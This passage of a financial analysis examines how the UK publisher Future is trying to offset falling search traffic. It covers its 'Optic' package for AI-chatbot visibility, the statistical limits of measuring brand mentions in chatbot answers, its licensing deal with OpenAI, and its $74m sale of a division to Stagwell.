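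On that reading, Future had delivered £2m of work in the five months since it presented Optic to investors, and had to deliver £8m in the remaining four and a half, at more than four times the monthly rate. That is possible if most clients signed in the spring. However, "booked" could also mean that Future had included £10m in its own forecast, or it could cover the full value of larger campaigns that include Optic. Future sells Optic together with Helix and other advertising, so it may be unclear how much of a £500,000 campaign to attribute to AI visibility.

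Neither Business Quarter nor Conway gives a figure for Optic in reporting the full-year results.

### How well AI visibility can be measured

Future says Similarweb, Peec, Ahrefs and Promptwatch, which sell data on AI answers, recognise its strength in AI visibility. Companies like these typically ask several chatbots a list of questions, repeat them over time, and count how often the answers name a brand or link to a website.

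A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so small changes may be due to chance. If a phone appears in a share *p* of *n* independent answers, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the phone appears in 20 of 100 answers, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. A rise from 20% to 26% after the client buys Optic could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size, the tracking company would need nearly 800 answers from before the campaign and nearly 800 from after it.

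Collecting more answers doesn't solve the problem of choosing which questions to test. Outside companies don't have a full record of what people ask ChatGPT, so they have to guess or use samples. A client could appear in most answers to "best phone for night photography" and gain very little if few people ask that. Answers may also depend on the user's location and earlier conversations, and a new version of the model can change them suddenly.

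A ranking of websites is even less informative for an advertiser. Profound found that TechRadar was the third most cited source on ChatGPT, but that ranking covers the whole site, which is mostly ordinary journalism. It doesn't show that chatbots would cite a sponsored article about a Samsung phone there, or that the article's readers would buy the phone. An advertiser with 40 products could test a campaign more fairly by choosing 20 at random to include and comparing their visibility and sales with those of the other 20.

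### The deal with OpenAI

Future also supplies its articles directly to OpenAI. OpenAI (2024) announced the original agreement, covering more than 200 Future brands, on 4 December 2024. GamesIndustry.biz's *UK specialist media publisher Future signs strategic partnership with OpenAI* reported that ChatGPT would show material from these brands with attribution and links to the full articles. Future would also use OpenAI's tools in sales, marketing and editorial work.

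Future (2026) and OpenAI announced the renewal on 3 December 2026, almost exactly two years after the first deal. The renewed deal includes the company-wide use of ChatGPT Enterprise that Kerr reported.

It is unclear how much OpenAI pays Future, or whether part of the payment is in software. A licence fee would be unusually profitable because Future has already paid for the articles. If Future received £12m a year, for example, that would be less than 2% of its revenue but could add nearly 7% to its EBITDA.

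The agreement may also help Optic. OpenAI had been working with Future for a year when Li Ying told investors about TechRadar's high ranking on ChatGPT. If the deal made ChatGPT more likely to cite Future's articles, some of the visibility Future sells to advertisers depends on OpenAI continuing to renew the deal. OpenAI is also signing other publishers. Under a November 2026 agreement with the owner of *Le Figaro*, it will show summaries and excerpts of the French newspaper's articles with links to the originals.

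Links in ChatGPT could bring Future some visits, but a ChatGPT summary, like an AI Overview, can give readers what they need without a visit to the site. With a licence fee, the publisher at least gets paid when that happens.

### How much of the lost income Future has replaced

Revenue from most of the new products should appear in Future's accounts as direct advertising. Direct advertising grew by 8% in the half-year to March 2026, an increase of roughly £3.4m from about £42m. Over the same period, affiliate income fell by £12.2m and programmatic advertising by about £6m, so the growth replaced less than a fifth of the roughly £18m lost. Direct advertising would have had to grow by 43% to replace all of it.

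The £10m of Optic bookings is for a full year, so £5m is the fair figure to compare with a half-year's losses. Even if all of that were extra, the total would be £8.4m, less than half of the loss. But Optic is an advertising package, so Future probably counts its income within direct advertising, and adding the two would count some of the money twice. Some clients may also have paid for Optic with money they would otherwise have spent on ordinary campaigns with Future.

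Direct advertising in the US grew by 22% in the three months to March, compared with 7% for the full half-year. A few large campaigns could account for the faster growth, but it is also consistent with the new products starting to sell.

The full-year results show only a modest improvement. Business Quarter reports that organic revenue in consumer publishing fell by 5% over the year to September 2026. It had fallen by 6% in the first half, so it probably fell by about 4% in the second. Programmatic advertising and affiliate income were still weak. Future expects the group's organic revenue to fall again in the year to September 2027, along with its profit margin, so it doesn't expect the new products to make up for the losses within a year.

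### The sale to Stagwell

The $74m sale of Future's business division raises money to repay debt but does not replace search traffic. Future announced the sale with its annual results on 3 December 2026. It had confirmed in an earlier stock exchange notice, *Response to media speculation*, that it was considering options for the division.

Stagwell will pay $35m when the sale completes, which Future expects in January 2027, then $20.5m six months later and $18.5m six months after that. The later payments have no further conditions, according to a summary of Future's announcement. The full price is about £57m, compared with the division's net assets of £45.8m.

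Future will use the money to reduce its gross debt. Repaying £57m would save about £3.8m a year in interest, at the 6.75% average rate on its fixed-rate borrowing. The division made £13.5m of adjusted EBITDA in the year to September 2026, so Future is giving up much more profit than it will save in interest.

At 4.2 times EBITDA, the price still looks reasonable by the standards of Future's own shares. In May, investors valued the whole company at a little over three times EBITDA. Future may end up paying more than twice as much for each pound of SheerLuxe's profit.

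Future expects its debt to rise relative to its profit in the six months to March 2027, before Stagwell's later payments bring it down. Lower profit in the rest of the company is a more likely cause of the rise than the sale. If net debt was still 1.6 times EBITDA, as in March 2026, losing the division's profit and receiving the first $35m would leave the ratio almost unchanged. Once Stagwell has paid in full, the sale should reduce the ratio from 1.6 to about 1.4, if nothing else changes.

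The division was also one of the steadier parts of Future. Its organic revenue hardly changed over the year, while consumer publishing shrank by 5% and Go.Compare by 3%. It earns money from newsletters, webinars and events as well as websites, so in some ways it already worked the way Future wants its consumer brands to work. After the sale, Future will depend slightly more on the businesses that Google's changes have hurt.

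Stagwell may also become a customer or partner of the consumer brands. Conway reports that it is exploring a "broader strategic commercial relationship" with them. Stagwell has about 70 marketing agencies and 4,000 clients, so it could bring Future a lot of direct advertising. In October it bought Freestar, which sells advertising space for publishers (Rijo, 2026, *Stagwell acquires Freestar, putting publisher ad sales under an agency group*). Because Stagwell now both buys and sells advertising, it could help Future sell its advertising space, but it would also have an interest in keeping prices low for its own clients.

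### Whether Future can stay visible with fewer journalists

Chatbots can cite TechRadar on a new phone only if TechRadar has tested or written about it. Old reviews will stay online after the January and October redundancies, so Future's visibility may hold up for a while, but those reviews won't help a client that wants to promote next year's phone. If the cuts reduce the number of original reviews, they will gradually weaken Optic, as well as Future's bargaining position when the OpenAI deal next comes up for renewal.

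This also changes which articles are worth paying for. After two years of falling traffic, the hypothetical laptop guide was losing £860 a year, counting only its income from advertising and commission. If chatbots often cite the guide and those citations help Future earn more than £860 a year in extra profit from Optic, Future should keep updating it. But it is very hard to tell how much a single guide or reviewer contributes to an Optic contract. A manager who judges a site by its page views and commission could easily cut work that Optic depends on.

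Li Ying agrees that the reporting matters, and said in May that Future's "trusted, human-originated and specialist content is more important than ever". Future reconciles this with the cuts by saying that it is concentrating its resources on the brands where they will earn the most. It closed about ten brands during the year. That reasoning makes sense for a small site that few people read and no chatbot cites, but it is less convincing for TechRadar, which lost staff in both rounds and whose ranking Li Ying used to show investors how visible Future was.

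Future may not need to publish as much as it used to, because its visibility in chatbot answers depends partly on how much its competitors publish. Business Insider has closed most of its product recommendation business, and IGN has cut staff. If competitors test fewer products, chatbots will have fewer other reviews to cite.

City AM reported in May that the shares had fallen sharply over four years as investors questioned whether digital growth could replace declining magazine income. Conway, however, thinks the shares have fallen too far since the spring profit warning, and that Stagwell's interest in a wider relationship suggests it sees potential in the consumer brands. But exploring a relationship commits Stagwell to very little, and it has so far agreed to buy only the business division. The shares rose 10% the day before the sale and annual results were announced, which Conway attributes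 to speculation about a deal, but barely moved on the news.
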